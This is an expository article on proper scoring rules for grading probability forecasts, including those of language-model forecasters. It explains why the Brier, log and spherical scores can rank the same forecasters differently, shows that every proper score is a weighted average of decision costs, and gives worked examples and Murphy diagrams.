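# When different proper scoring rules disagree about which AI forecaster is better

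## What a proper scoring rule measures and what it leaves open

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast with a number, based on the probability the forecaster gave an event and whether the event happened. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster who wants the best average score can do no better than report the probability they actually believe. Meteorologists were using such rules to check rain forecasts by 1950, and researchers now rank language models with the same formulas. There are infinitely many proper rules, and two of them can rank the same pair of forecasters in opposite orders.

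The forecaster may be a person, a statistical model or a language model. The statistician Leonard Savage, who worked out much of the theory in a 1971 paper, called an expert "a mechanism, possibly with human components, generating numbers" that you consider in place of your own probabilities (quoted in Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on that paper). *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) has a typical modern example. One of its questions, dated July 1, 2026, is whether the UK economy grew by more than 0.6% in the second quarter, going by the initial official figure. A language-model agent answers with a probability, and on August 13 the statistics office publishes the figure that resolves the question.

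### Why not count correct answers?

Grading a forecaster by its percentage of correct calls discards most of the information in its forecasts, because any probability above one half counts as a yes and any below as a no. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that two models that give the same event probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same call. If the event doesn't happen, each model gets one error, although the second was far more confident in the wrong answer.

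Counting correct forecasts also gives the forecaster no reason to report an exact probability. As *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) puts it, the probability only has to be "on the correct side of" one half. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 can expect the same percentage correct from reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 1.

The percentage of correct forecasts is even less informative when events are rare. Suppose a certain kind of bank failure happens in one year out of a hundred. One forecaster says 0.01 every year, and another says 0.001 in the quiet years and 0.3 just before the failure. Most depositors would prefer the second forecaster, but both are right 99% of the time because 0.3 still counts as a no.

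### Three scores, worked for a forecast of 0.8

In the formulas below, f is the probability the forecaster gives to the event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The three scores are losses, so lower is better and a perfect forecast gets 0.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between f and y. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

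The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.223 if the event happens and 1.609 if it does not, since the forecast gave that second outcome a probability of 0.2. The loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite when an event happens that the forecaster gave a probability of 0.

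The *spherical score* uses the length of the vector (0.8, 0.2), whose coordinates are the probabilities forecast for the two outcomes. That length is √(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.825. The loss is 1 − p/0.825, where p is the probability forecast for the outcome that occurred.

| Score | Loss | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (f − y)² | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Log | −ln(probability on the actual outcome) | 0.223 | 1.609 |
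| Spherical | 1 − (probability on the actual outcome) / √(f² + (1 − f)²) | 0.030 | 0.757 |

Comparing sizes down a column is meaningless, because doubling every loss under a rule would change nothing of substance. The ratios along the rows are more interesting. This forecaster's loss for the wrong outcome is 16 times the loss for the right one under the Brier score, about 7 times under the log score and about 25 times under the spherical score.

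Sign conventions vary. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard reference, treats all three rules as rewards, so higher is better. Forecasters rank the same either way.

### Propriety

Suppose the event has probability q and the forecaster reports f. Under the Brier score the loss is (1 − f)² with probability q and f² otherwise, so

expected loss = q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²

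= q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q). The other term is zero when f = q and positive otherwise, so reporting q is the unique best choice. A rule is proper if, for every q, no report has a lower expected loss than q, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher one. Counting errors is proper but not strictly proper.

The log and spherical scores are also strictly proper. Under the log score, the extra loss from reporting f when the true probability is q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f)), which is zero only at f = q. Under the spherical score, the extra loss depends on the angle between the vectors (f, 1 − f) and (q, 1 − q), and is zero only when they point in the same direction.

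Many sensible-looking formulas are not proper. One example is the absolute, rather than squared, difference between f and y. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports it expects a loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but would expect a loss of only 0.30 by reporting 1. The formula therefore rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery warn against a closely related score that has the same "intuitive appeal".

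We can read q as the forecaster's own belief or as the frequency with which events of this kind happen. On the first reading, propriety is about honesty, because forecasters can't improve the score they expect by reporting something other than their belief. On the second, it is about accuracy, because a forecaster who knows the frequency and reports it gets the best expected score. Both readings concern averages. On a single question, a reckless forecaster can easily win, because a claim of certainty receives no penalty if it comes true.

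In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system" instead of studying the weather. His formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the one-term version in the table. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) proposed a method for encouraging accurate probability estimates, and Gneiting and Raftery trace the log score back at least that far. By the time Savage's paper came out in December 1971, the difficulty was that there were too many proper rules. Adding any positive multiple of the Brier score to any positive multiple of the log score, for example, gives another strictly proper rule.

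### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, it rains on 80% of the occasions when the forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. Brier's paper has an early example of poor calibration, a series of 85 forecasts in which it rained on only about half of the occasions when the stated probability was 0.8 or higher.

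Calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing a day for a picnic. This forecaster lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give different probabilities to occasions that turn out differently.

The opposite case is a forecaster Savage called the "perfect fool", who always gives a very small probability to what actually occurs. Suppose the fool gives rain a probability of 0.01 before every wet day and 0.99 before every dry one. The forecasts discriminate perfectly between wet and dry days, and anyone who noticed the pattern could subtract each one from 1 to get excellent forecasts. Taken at face value, though, they have an average Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1.

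A proper score responds to both qualities, and one can split it to see how much each contributes. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes the split as

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Each stated probability can be corrected by replacing it with the frequency at which the event followed it. The miscalibration is the resulting drop in average loss. The uncertainty is the average loss of a forecaster who always states the event's overall frequency, and the discrimination is how much lower the average loss of the corrected forecasts is.

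As an example, a forecaster is graded with the Brier score over 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. On 40 of the days the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8, and it rains on 24 of those, a frequency of 0.6. On the other 60 days the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.1, and it rains on 6, a frequency of exactly 0.1.

- Miscalibration comes only from the 40 overconfident days: 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.016.
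- Discrimination measures how far the two frequencies lie from the overall 0.3: 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.060.
- Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210.

The average score is 0.016 − 0.060 + 0.210 = 0.166. This is better than the 0.210 from always forecasting 0.3, even though the forecaster is overconfident on four days out of ten.

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that proper scores in general, not just the Brier score, combine a part for calibration with a part for the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration.

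Judging forecasts by calibration alone can be badly misleading, because an adjustment can improve calibration while making the forecasts worse overall. Resin re-examined an experiment on image classifiers, which assign probabilities to the possible labels of a picture. The experiment's designers had recommended one method of adjusting those probabilities because it did best on their measure of calibration error. On one standard set of images, the method cut miscalibration to about a seventh of its original level, but it also removed distinctions the classifiers had previously made between pictures. The Brier score more than doubled, and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. On a harder set with a hundred labels, accuracy fell from 78% to 48%.

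A forecaster that is good at distinguishing questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no can get a good Brier score even if it is overconfident. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* notes this of language-model agents. The benchmark reports a separate measure of calibration alongside the Brier score because overconfidence matters to anyone who has to weigh the stated probability against costs.

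The uncertainty term depends on the questions and not on the forecaster, so a low average score may only mean that the questions were easy. Gneiting and Raftery regard scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same situations, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* accordingly compares each pair of models on the questions that both answered. The uncertainty term is then the same for both models and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

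### Two forecasters who both miss

Under a proper scoring rule, expected loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. But propriety puts very little constraint on how fast the loss rises as the report moves away from that probability, so it doesn't settle which of two imperfect forecasters is better.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.10. Ann says 0.02 and Bob says 0.20. These are the expected losses, next to those of someone who reports the truth:

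| Score | Truth (0.10) | Ann (0.02) | Bob (0.20) | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0900 | 0.0964 | 0.1000 | Ann |
| Log | 0.325 | 0.409 | 0.362 | Bob |
| Spherical | 0.0945 | 0.0981 | 0.1026 | Ann |

The truthful report scores best in every row, as it must under a proper scoring rule. Which of the other two scores better depends on the rule. Ann does better under the Brier score, which depends only on distance from the true probability, because she is off by 0.08 and Bob by 0.10. Bob does better under the log score because he made the event only twice as likely as it really was, while Ann made it five times less likely. This disagreement does not mean that either rule is flawed, and more data will not resolve it because these scores are already long-run averages.

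Proper rules can disagree about Ann and Bob because the two err on opposite sides of the truth. If they had said 0.20 and 0.30, no proper rule would have ranked 0.30 higher. But a real forecaster answers hundreds of questions, too high on some and too low on others, and the true probabilities usually can't be observed. Rankings based on real records do change with the rule, and *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) cautions weather services about this.

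People use the same formula for two purposes, which is part of the trouble. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish *elicitation*, which uses the score to encourage careful and honest reports, from *evaluation*, which uses it to rank competitors. Propriety is exactly what elicitation needs, but for evaluation it only rules out some bad formulas and leaves infinitely many to choose from.

Savage met the same difficulty when studying elicitation. He thought it important to learn in what respects one proper rule is better than another, but found the question "surprisingly unproductive". In the section that Sono quotes, he observed that an ideal respondent answers every proper rule in the same way, so any grounds for choosing among the rules must come from how real people fall short of the ideal. Two finished sets of forecasts both fall short, and someone comparing them must decide which shortfall is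 worse. That depends on what people do with the forecasts. The link between scores and use is mathematically exact, because every proper score is an average of the losses of users who act at different probability thresholds.

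## Theory: every proper score is a weighted average of decision costs

The simplest user of a probability forecast only has to decide whether to pay for protection or take the risk. For example, an orchard owner can spend $200 to run heaters tonight, or leave them off and lose $1,000 worth of blossom if there is a frost. A forecast is useful to this owner only if it leads to the cheaper choice more often.

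### One user, one threshold

Let C be the cost of protection, L the loss it prevents and p the probability of the event. Protection always costs C, while going without it costs pL on average. Protection is therefore cheaper when pL > C, or p > C/L. The ratio C/L is the user's *decision threshold*, θ, also called the cost-loss ratio. The orchard owner's threshold is 200/1,000 = 0.2, so the heaters should go on whenever the chance of frost is above 20%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this way of costing forecasts to a 1922 article by A. Ångström on weather warnings.

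No forecast can save the owner every expense. Before a frost, even someone who knew the future would spend the $200. So it makes sense to charge a forecast only for the money that perfect foresight would have saved:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| User acts | 0 | C |
| User does not act | L − C | 0 |

Dividing every entry by L puts all users on one scale. The result is the *elementary score* for threshold θ, which Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, define as follows:

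- θ for a false alarm, when the forecast is above θ and the event does not happen;
- 1 − θ for a miss, when the forecast is θ or lower and the event happens;
- 0 otherwise.

For the orchard owner a false alarm scores 0.2 and a miss 0.8, which correspond to $200 and $800.

The elementary score is itself a proper scoring rule. If the event has probability q, a forecast above θ has an expected loss of (1 − q)θ and a forecast at or below θ has an expected loss of q(1 − θ). The first minus the second is

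(1 − q)θ − q(1 − θ) = θ − q,

so a forecast above θ is better exactly when q is above θ. A forecaster who reports q always puts the user on the right side. The elementary score is not strictly proper, though, because the orchard owner runs the heaters for a forecast of 0.21 just as for one of 0.99. Counting wrong calls is the same as using twice the elementary score for θ = 0.5.

### Choices that don't look like insurance

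Other decisions between two actions reduce to the same form. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. With the umbrella, she loses 1 unit of well-being if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. Without it, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. If x is her probability of rain, her expected loss is x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − x with the umbrella and 4x without it, so carrying it is better when x is above 2/5.

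Alice loses at least 1 whenever it rains, so Levinstein subtracts that unavoidable loss. This leaves a loss of 2 for carrying the umbrella on a dry day and 3 for getting wet. Levinstein calls their sum, 5, the stakes of the decision. Dividing both losses by 5 gives 2/5 for the false alarm and 3/5 for the miss, which is the elementary score for θ = 2/5. In the orchard, the stakes are C + (L − C) = L.

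A choice among three actions has two thresholds. Suppose the orchard owner could also heat only the most delicate rows, at a cost of $60, and would then lose $400 in a frost. The expected expense is 1,000p for doing nothing, 60 + 400p for heating some rows and 200 for heating everything. Doing nothing is cheapest when p is below 0.10, partial heating when p is between 0.10 and 0.35, and full heating above that. The money lost through imperfect forecasting turns out to be

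$600 × (elementary score for θ = 0.10) + $400 × (elementary score for θ = 0.35).

For example, if the forecast is 0.05 and there is a frost, both elementary scores record a miss, and the total is 600 × 0.90 + 400 × 0.65 = $800. This matches the owner's avoidable loss, because the owner lost $1,000 and could have spent only $200 instead. A weighted sum of elementary scores can therefore describe one person's complicated decision as well as several people's simple ones.

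### From a sum to a scoring rule

Whoever grades a public forecaster seldom knows which decisions people will base on the forecasts. One way to proceed is to add up the losses of users at all thresholds between 0 and 1, with a *weight function* w(θ) to set how much each threshold counts:

score = ∫ (elementary score for θ) × w(θ) dθ, from θ = 0 to θ = 1.

Levinstein interprets the weight on a threshold θ as how likely a decision with that threshold is, multiplied by its average stakes. Someone who is as likely to face a decision with θ = 1/2 and stakes of 1 as one with θ = 2/3 and stakes of 15 should give θ = 2/3 15 times the weight of θ = 1/2.

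The integral simplifies once the outcome is known. If the event happens, the only users who lose anything are those who failed to act, and their thresholds are at or above the forecast f. If it does not happen, the only losers are those who acted, and their thresholds are below f. So

loss if the event happens = ∫ (1 − θ) w(θ) dθ, from f to 1

loss if it does not = ∫ θ w(θ) dθ, from 0 to f.

Any nonnegative weight function gives a proper score in this way, because an honest report minimises every user's expected loss. Conversely, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is an average of this kind for some choice of weights.

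Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) reached an early version of the result in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, while looking for strictly proper scores for tests on which students state a probability for each answer. For questions with two possible answers, they found the necessary and sufficient condition for a score to be strictly proper, which let them generate a "virtually inexhaustible number" of such scoring systems. Mark Schervish proved the most general form of the result in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Flores and colleagues also credit him with the insight that the integral runs over yes-or-no decisions with different cost ratios.

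### Why no proper score escapes

The converse has a short proof if the losses are smooth functions of the forecast. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, give one that needs only a first course in calculus. Write S₁(f) for the loss when the event happens and S₀(f) for the loss when it does not. If the event has probability q, the expected loss is

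q S₁(f) + (1 − q) S₀(f).

For a proper rule this is lowest at f = q, so its slope there must be zero:

q S₁′(q) + (1 − q) S₀′(q) = 0.

Rearranging gives

−S₁′(q) / (1 − q) = S₀′(q) / q.

The two sides are equal for every q, so we can write their common value as w(q). Then S₀′(f) = f w(f) and S₁′(f) = −(1 − f) w(f). Integrating each from the perfect forecast, where the loss is zero, gives the two formulas above.

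The weight w is never negative. Substituting the two slopes into the expected loss shows that its slope at a forecast f is (f − q) w(f). If w were negative around some value, a forecaster whose belief q was in that region could lower the expected loss by reporting a slightly different probability, and the rule would not be proper.

A proper rule has two loss curves, one for each outcome, but once its designer chooses the loss for a non-event, propriety determines the loss for an event, up to a constant. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives another accessible proof, under some restrictive assumptions, and connects the integral to a second standard description of proper scores, in terms of Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence is the gap at q between a convex curve and its tangent at f. For a proper score, this gap is the extra loss from reporting f when the probability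 is q, and w is the second derivative of the curve.

In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane restate the 1989 theorem with its exact conditions. The losses must have a lower limit, which one can set to zero for a perfect forecast, and must be finite for every forecast strictly between 0 and 1. Neither loss may jump at its perfect forecast, and the loss for an event that happens may not jump to infinity at a forecast of 0. A convention sets the value at any other jump. Under these conditions, a rule is proper if and only if it has the integral form, and strictly proper if and only if every interval of thresholds also receives some weight.

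The theorem allows lumps of weight at single thresholds as well as smooth weight functions. A lump of 2 at θ = 0.5, with no weight elsewhere, gives the proportion of wrong calls. Schervish and colleagues also give an example with both kinds of weight, the Brier score plus a penalty of 1/2 whenever the forecast is on the wrong side of 0.5. This rule is strictly proper even though it jumps at 0.5. Its weight is the Brier score's weight plus a lump of 1 at θ = 0.5.

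### Back to Ann and Bob

The representation explains why Ann and Bob, who gave 0.02 and 0.20 to an event with a true probability of 0.10, came out in different orders under different rules. A wrong forecast harms only the users whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the truth, since everyone else takes the same action as they would have with the true probability. A user in that gap expects to lose an extra |θ − q|, from the calculation for a single threshold. Hence

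extra expected loss = ∫ |θ − q| w(θ) dθ, over the thresholds between f and q.

Ann's forecast misleads users with thresholds from 0.02 to 0.10, and Bob's misleads users with thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20. Bob does worse when all thresholds have equal weight, because his range is wider. But the log score's weight is about 51 at a threshold of 0.02, 11 at 0.10 and 6 at 0.20, so errors by the users Ann misleads count for much more.

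The formula also shows why no proper rule could have ranked 0.30 above 0.20. Both forecasts are too high, and the thresholds between 0.10 and 0.30 include all those between 0.10 and 0.20. A forecast of 0.30 therefore misleads every user whom 0.20 would mislead, as well as those with thresholds between 0.20 and 0.30.

For small errors, Buja and colleagues approximate the integral for the extra loss as half the weight at q times (f − q)². Every smooth proper score with a positive weight at q is therefore close to a multiple of the Brier score when the forecast is close to the truth. Rules differ in how large that multiple is at each probability. Under the log score, a tiny error adds about 25 times as much loss when the true probability is near 0.01 as when it is near 0.5.

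### The weights behind the common rules

To find the weight function of any smooth proper rule, take the slope of the loss for a non-event and divide it by the forecast. For the Brier score the loss is f², the slope is 2f, and the weight is 2 at every threshold. Integrating confirms it:

loss if the event happens = ∫ 2(1 − θ) dθ, from f to 1, = (1 − f)²

loss if it does not = ∫ 2θ dθ, from 0 to f, = f².

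For the log score the loss for a non-event is −ln(1 − f), whose slope is 1/(1 − f), so the weight is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). One factor cancels in each integral:

loss if the event happens = ∫ (1/θ) dθ, from f to 1, = −ln f

loss if it does not = ∫ 1/(1 − θ) dθ, from 0 to f, = −ln(1 − f).

The same procedure applied to the spherical score gives (θ² + (1 − θ)²)^(−3/2). All three weight functions are symmetric, so a threshold of 0.01 counts the same as one of 0.99:

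| Rule | Weight function | θ = 0.01 or 0.99 | θ = 0.10 or 0.90 | θ = 0.25 or 0.75 | θ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | 101 | 11.1 | 5.33 | 4 |
| Spherical | (θ² + (1 − θ)²)^(−3/2) | 1.03 | 1.35 | 2.02 | 2.83 |

Only the shape of the weights along each row matters, since doubling a rule's weights doubles its scores. Published weights for the Brier score differ by a factor of 2. Ehm and colleagues give the weight as 2, as here. Buja and colleagues give it as 1, which strictly produces half the Brier score, and Flores and colleagues also omit the factor, describing the score as a plain average over thresholds.

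Levinstein describes a bet for which the Brier score is exactly the right score. A ticket pays $2 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and you are offered it at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. You should buy if your probability is above half the price. All thresholds are equally likely and the stakes are always $2, so multiplying the two gives a weight of 2 at every threshold. In the orchard example, this corresponds to growers who all stand to lose the same amount and whose protection costs are spread evenly between zero and that amount.

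Flores and colleagues show that the log score spreads its weight evenly over the odds on a logarithmic scale. Thresholds between odds of 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 100 together get as much weight as those between 1 to 10 and even odds, although the first range covers less than one percentage point of probability and the second covers about 41. The total weight near 0 and near 1 is infinite. When an event happens after a forecast of 0, every user has missed it, and the users with thresholds near 0 lose the most from a miss, so the loss is infinite.

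The log score's extreme weighting is roughly right for some questions, such as Levinstein's example of whether a house will burn down in the coming year. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a great deal to someone buying insurance. But the log score also gives weight to thresholds between one in a million and one in ten million, even though nobody would act differently on those two probabilities. For rain, Levinstein prefers something like the spherical score, because decisions about umbrellas and picnics usually depend on whether rain is more likely than not.

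### The beta family

Buja and colleagues put many of these rules into one family, with weights

w(θ) = θ^(α − 1) (1 − θ)^(β − 1),

where α and β are numbers greater than −1. The formula is that of a beta distribution without the constant that makes the total equal to 1, and for some values, including those of the log score, the total is infinite. Setting α = β = 0 gives the log score and α = β = 1 gives half the Brier score. Below the log score, at α = β = −1/2, is a rule implicit in boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Its weights rise towards the ends even faster than those of the log score. In the other direction, larger equal values of α and β draw the weight towards the middle, and the limit is the proportion of wrong calls. The spherical score also favours the middle, but its weight function does not have the beta form.

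Unequal values of α and β put more weight on one side of the probability scale. When both are positive, the weight has mean α/(α + β) and becomes narrower as they grow. With α = 1 and β = 3, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.19. With α = 30 and β = 90, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is only about 0.04. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, call this last rule practically non-strict. In theory it still has a unique best report for every belief, but it would give almost the same score to a forecaster who always said 0.85 and one who always said 0.5, because hardly any weight lies between those two forecasts.

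Buja and colleagues designed the family for training models as much as for grading them. A simple model often cannot fit the probabilities well everywhere, so they suggest choosing α and β to make it fit best around the threshold that matters. They warn that the log and boosting losses can produce a model that classifies poorly at thresholds near both 0 and 1, because they weight both ends heavily.

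### What the reading as costs takes for granted

The representation holds mathematically whether or not anyone acts on the forecasts, but treating a score as an average of real costs requires further assumptions. Levinstein assumes that neither the forecast nor the action changes the probability of the event, which is reasonable when someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella but less so for a forecast of a bank run. Flores and colleagues assume that users take each forecast at face value. A user who noticed that events given a probability of 0.8 happened 60% of the time would correct for this and lose less than the score implies.

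Decisions must also be independent of one another. A hospital with ten free beds gives them to the ten patients at highest risk, whatever the probabilities, so the order of the forecasts matters, not whether each one is above a threshold. Flores and colleagues recommend other measures for such cases.

An average score over many questions applies the same weights to each question. Levinstein thinks the right weights usually differ between questions. Levinstein also thinks some questions should count for more overall, because more decisions depend on rain than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand.

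### Two forecasters and three rules

This example shows how different weights produce different rankings. Suppose 90 of 100 events happen. Forecaster A gives each of the 100 events a probability of 0.80, and forecaster B gives each 0.99, so A is underconfident and B is overconfident.

| Rule | A (always 0.80) | B (always 0.99) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1000 | 0.0981 | B |
| Log | 0.362 | 0.470 | A |
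| Spherical | 0.1026 | 0.0990 | B |

Users with thresholds below 0.80 act on both forecasts, and users with thresholds of 0.99 or more act on neither. The choice of forecaster makes no difference to them. A user between those limits always acts on B's forecasts and never on A's. With A, the user misses all 90 events, for an average loss of 0.9(1 − θ). With B, the user has 10 false alarms, for an average loss of 0.1θ. The difference is

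A's loss − B's loss = 0.9(1 − θ) − 0.1θ = 0.9 − θ.

So A is worse for thresholds between 0.80 and 0.90 and better for thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99. Suppose two users each lose $100 when an event catches them unprotected, and protection costs the first user $85 and the second $95. Following B means buying protection all 100 times, which costs the first user $8,500 and the second $9,500. Following A means never buying it and taking 90 losses, which costs either user $9,000. The first user is therefore right to prefer B, and the second is right to prefer A.

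Thresholds above 0.9 are common when the action is to go ahead with something that is safe only if the event happens. For instance, an engineer may want to be 99% sure that the main pump will work before running a plant without a backup. Such thresholds are less common when the action is to pay for protection, since few people would pay $95 to avoid losing $100.

Multiplying 0.9 − θ by each rule's weight and integrating from 0.80 to 0.99 gives back the gaps between the scores. For the Brier score the weight is 2, and the two parts of the integral are

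2 × 0.10²/2 = 0.0100 from 0.80 to 0.90, where A is worse

2 × 0.09²/2 = 0.0081 from 0.90 to 0.99, where B is worse.

The difference, 0.0019, is the gap between 0.1000 and 0.0981. For the log score, (0.9 − θ)/(θ(1 − θ)) splits into 0.9/θ − 0.1/(1 − θ). The first part of the integral is

0.9 ln(0.90/0.80) + 0.1 ln(0.10/0.20) = 0.0367

and the second is

0.9 ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.1 ln(0.01/0.10) = −0.1445.

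| Rule | Counts against A (θ from 0.80 to 0.90) | Counts against B (θ from 0.90 to 0.99) | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0100 | 0.0081 | +0.0019 |
| Log | 0.0367 | 0.1445 | −0.1078 |
| Spherical | 0.0082 | 0.0046 | +0.0036 |

All three rows use the same forecasts, outcomes and decisions. Under the log score, the weight rises from 6 at a threshold of 0.80 to 101 at 0.99, so the users whom B harms dominate the total. The spherical score's weight falls from 1.8 to 1.0 over the same range. The proportion of wrong calls puts all its weight at 0.5, where the two forecasters lead to the same actions, so they tie with 10 errors each.

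Within the beta family, the ranking changes somewhere between the log and Brier scores. A is still ahead at the halfway point, α = β = 1/2, with a loss of 0.128 against 0.138.

It would be wrong to conclude that the Brier and spherical scores always agree. If A says 0.81 instead and B says 0.995, the results are:

| Rule | A (always 0.81) | B (always 0.995) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0981 | 0.0990 | A |
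| Log | 0.356 | 0.534 | A |
| Spherical | 0.1009 | 0.0995 | B |

A's forecast is now slightly closer than B's to the true frequency (0.09 away compared with 0.095), which reverses the Brier ranking. B remains ahead under the spherical score because that score gives more weight to thresholds just below 0.90 than to those just above it. The log score is therefore not the only one that can rank the forecasters differently from the others.

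Each of these forecasters gives the same probability for every question, so only one range of thresholds affects the comparison. With real forecasts, the range differs from question to question, so an evaluator has to average the elementary scores over all questions. A Murphy diagram plots those averages against θ.

### Clipping changes the rule

An evaluator can avoid infinite log scores by *clipping* the forecasts, for example to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. Forecasts below 0.001 then count as 0.001, and those above 0.999 count as 0.999. Clipping replaces the log score with a different scoring rule.

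Clipping forecasts to the range from a to b is equivalent to setting the original score's weight w(θ) to zero outside that range, apart from constants that depend only on the outcome. If the event happens, the loss is the integral of (1 − θ) w(θ) from the clipped forecast to 1. The part above b is the same for every forecast because no clipped forecast is higher than b, and the part below a never enters because no clipped forecast is lower than a. If the event doesn't happen, the part below a is the same for every forecast and the part above b never enters. Flores and colleagues prove this for the Brier and log scores and use it to build scores for a chosen range of thresholds.

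With the log score and limits of 0.001 and 0.999, the largest possible loss on one question is −ln 0.001, or about 6.91. The smallest is about 0.001 instead of 0, which is the constant added to the weighted average of decision costs. The score is still proper but no longer strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a one-in-a-million probability gets the same expected score for reporting that, 0, or 0.001, so forecasters who differ only in that range get the same score. That range may matter most for questions about rare disasters.

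The choice of clipping limits can also change which forecaster scores better. Limits of 0.001 and 0.999 leave the original forecasts of 0.80 and 0.99 unchanged, so A still has the lower log loss, 0.362 against B's 0.470. But limits of 0.05 and 0.95 change all of B's forecasts to 0.95, which reduces B's loss to 0.346 and puts B ahead. Any upper limit between 0.80 and about 0.96 has the same effect on the ranking, because clipping removes the users with the highest thresholds from the average, and B's overconfidence caused large losses for those users.

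## Theory: when one forecaster is better under every proper score

For some pairs of forecasters, unlike those in the examples so far, no change of weights can reverse the ranking. Forecaster A *dominates* forecaster B if A's average loss is no higher than B's under every proper scoring rule. Anyone choosing between the two can then do so without deciding which rule to use.

Every proper score is a weighted average of elementary scores, so we can compare two forecasters under all proper scores without checking each one. A forecaster's average elementary score at a decision threshold θ is the average loss, over all the questions, of a user who acts whenever the forecast is above θ. A dominates B exactly when A's average is no higher than B's at every threshold between 0 and 1.

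Each elementary score is itself a proper score, so if A does worse than B at even one threshold, A does not dominate B. Conversely, if A does at least as well as B at every threshold, it also does at least as well in any weighted average over thresholds, because the weights are never negative.

A plot of these averages against θ is a *Murphy diagram*. Ehm and colleagues named it after Allan Murphy, who described similar plots for weather forecasts in 1977, and they trace the idea to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier.

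### Two calibrated forecasters and their curves

Suppose Carol and Dan forecast the same 1,000 questions, of which 500 resolve yes.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Questions | Resolved yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 0.1 | 500 | 50 |
| Carol | 0.9 | 500 | 450 |
| Dan | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Dan | 0.5 | 400 | 200 |
| Dan | 1 | 300 | 300 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. Carol is always fairly confident, while Dan is either certain or has no idea.

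A user who follows Carol and has a threshold θ between 0.1 and 0.9 acts only when she says 0.9. That user has 50 false alarms, with a loss of θ each, and 50 misses, with a loss of 1 − θ each, so the average loss is 0.05 for every threshold in that range. A user with a threshold below 0.1 acts on all 1,000 questions and has 500 false alarms, for an average loss of 0.5θ. A user with a threshold of 0.9 or above never acts and has 500 misses, for an average loss of 0.5(1 − θ).

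A user who relies on Dan's forecasts and has a threshold below 0.5 acts on the forecasts of 0.5 and 1. This produces 200 false alarms and an average loss of 0.2θ. If the threshold is 0.5 or higher, the user acts only on the forecasts of 1 and misses 200 events, so the average loss is 0.2(1 − θ).

| Threshold | Carol | Dan | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.010 | Dan |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.020 | Dan |
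| 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 | Tie |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.100 | Carol |
| 0.75 | 0.050 | 0.050 | Tie |
| 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.020 | Dan |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.010 | Dan |

On the diagram, Carol's curve is a plateau with sloping ends, and Dan's is a triangle whose tip rises above the plateau. The curves cross at 0.25 and 0.75, so neither forecaster dominates. The common rules split as well:

| Rule | Carol | Dan | Better |
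|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.090 | 0.100 | Carol |
| Log | 0.325 | 0.277 | Dan |
| Spherical | 0.094 | 0.117 | Carol |

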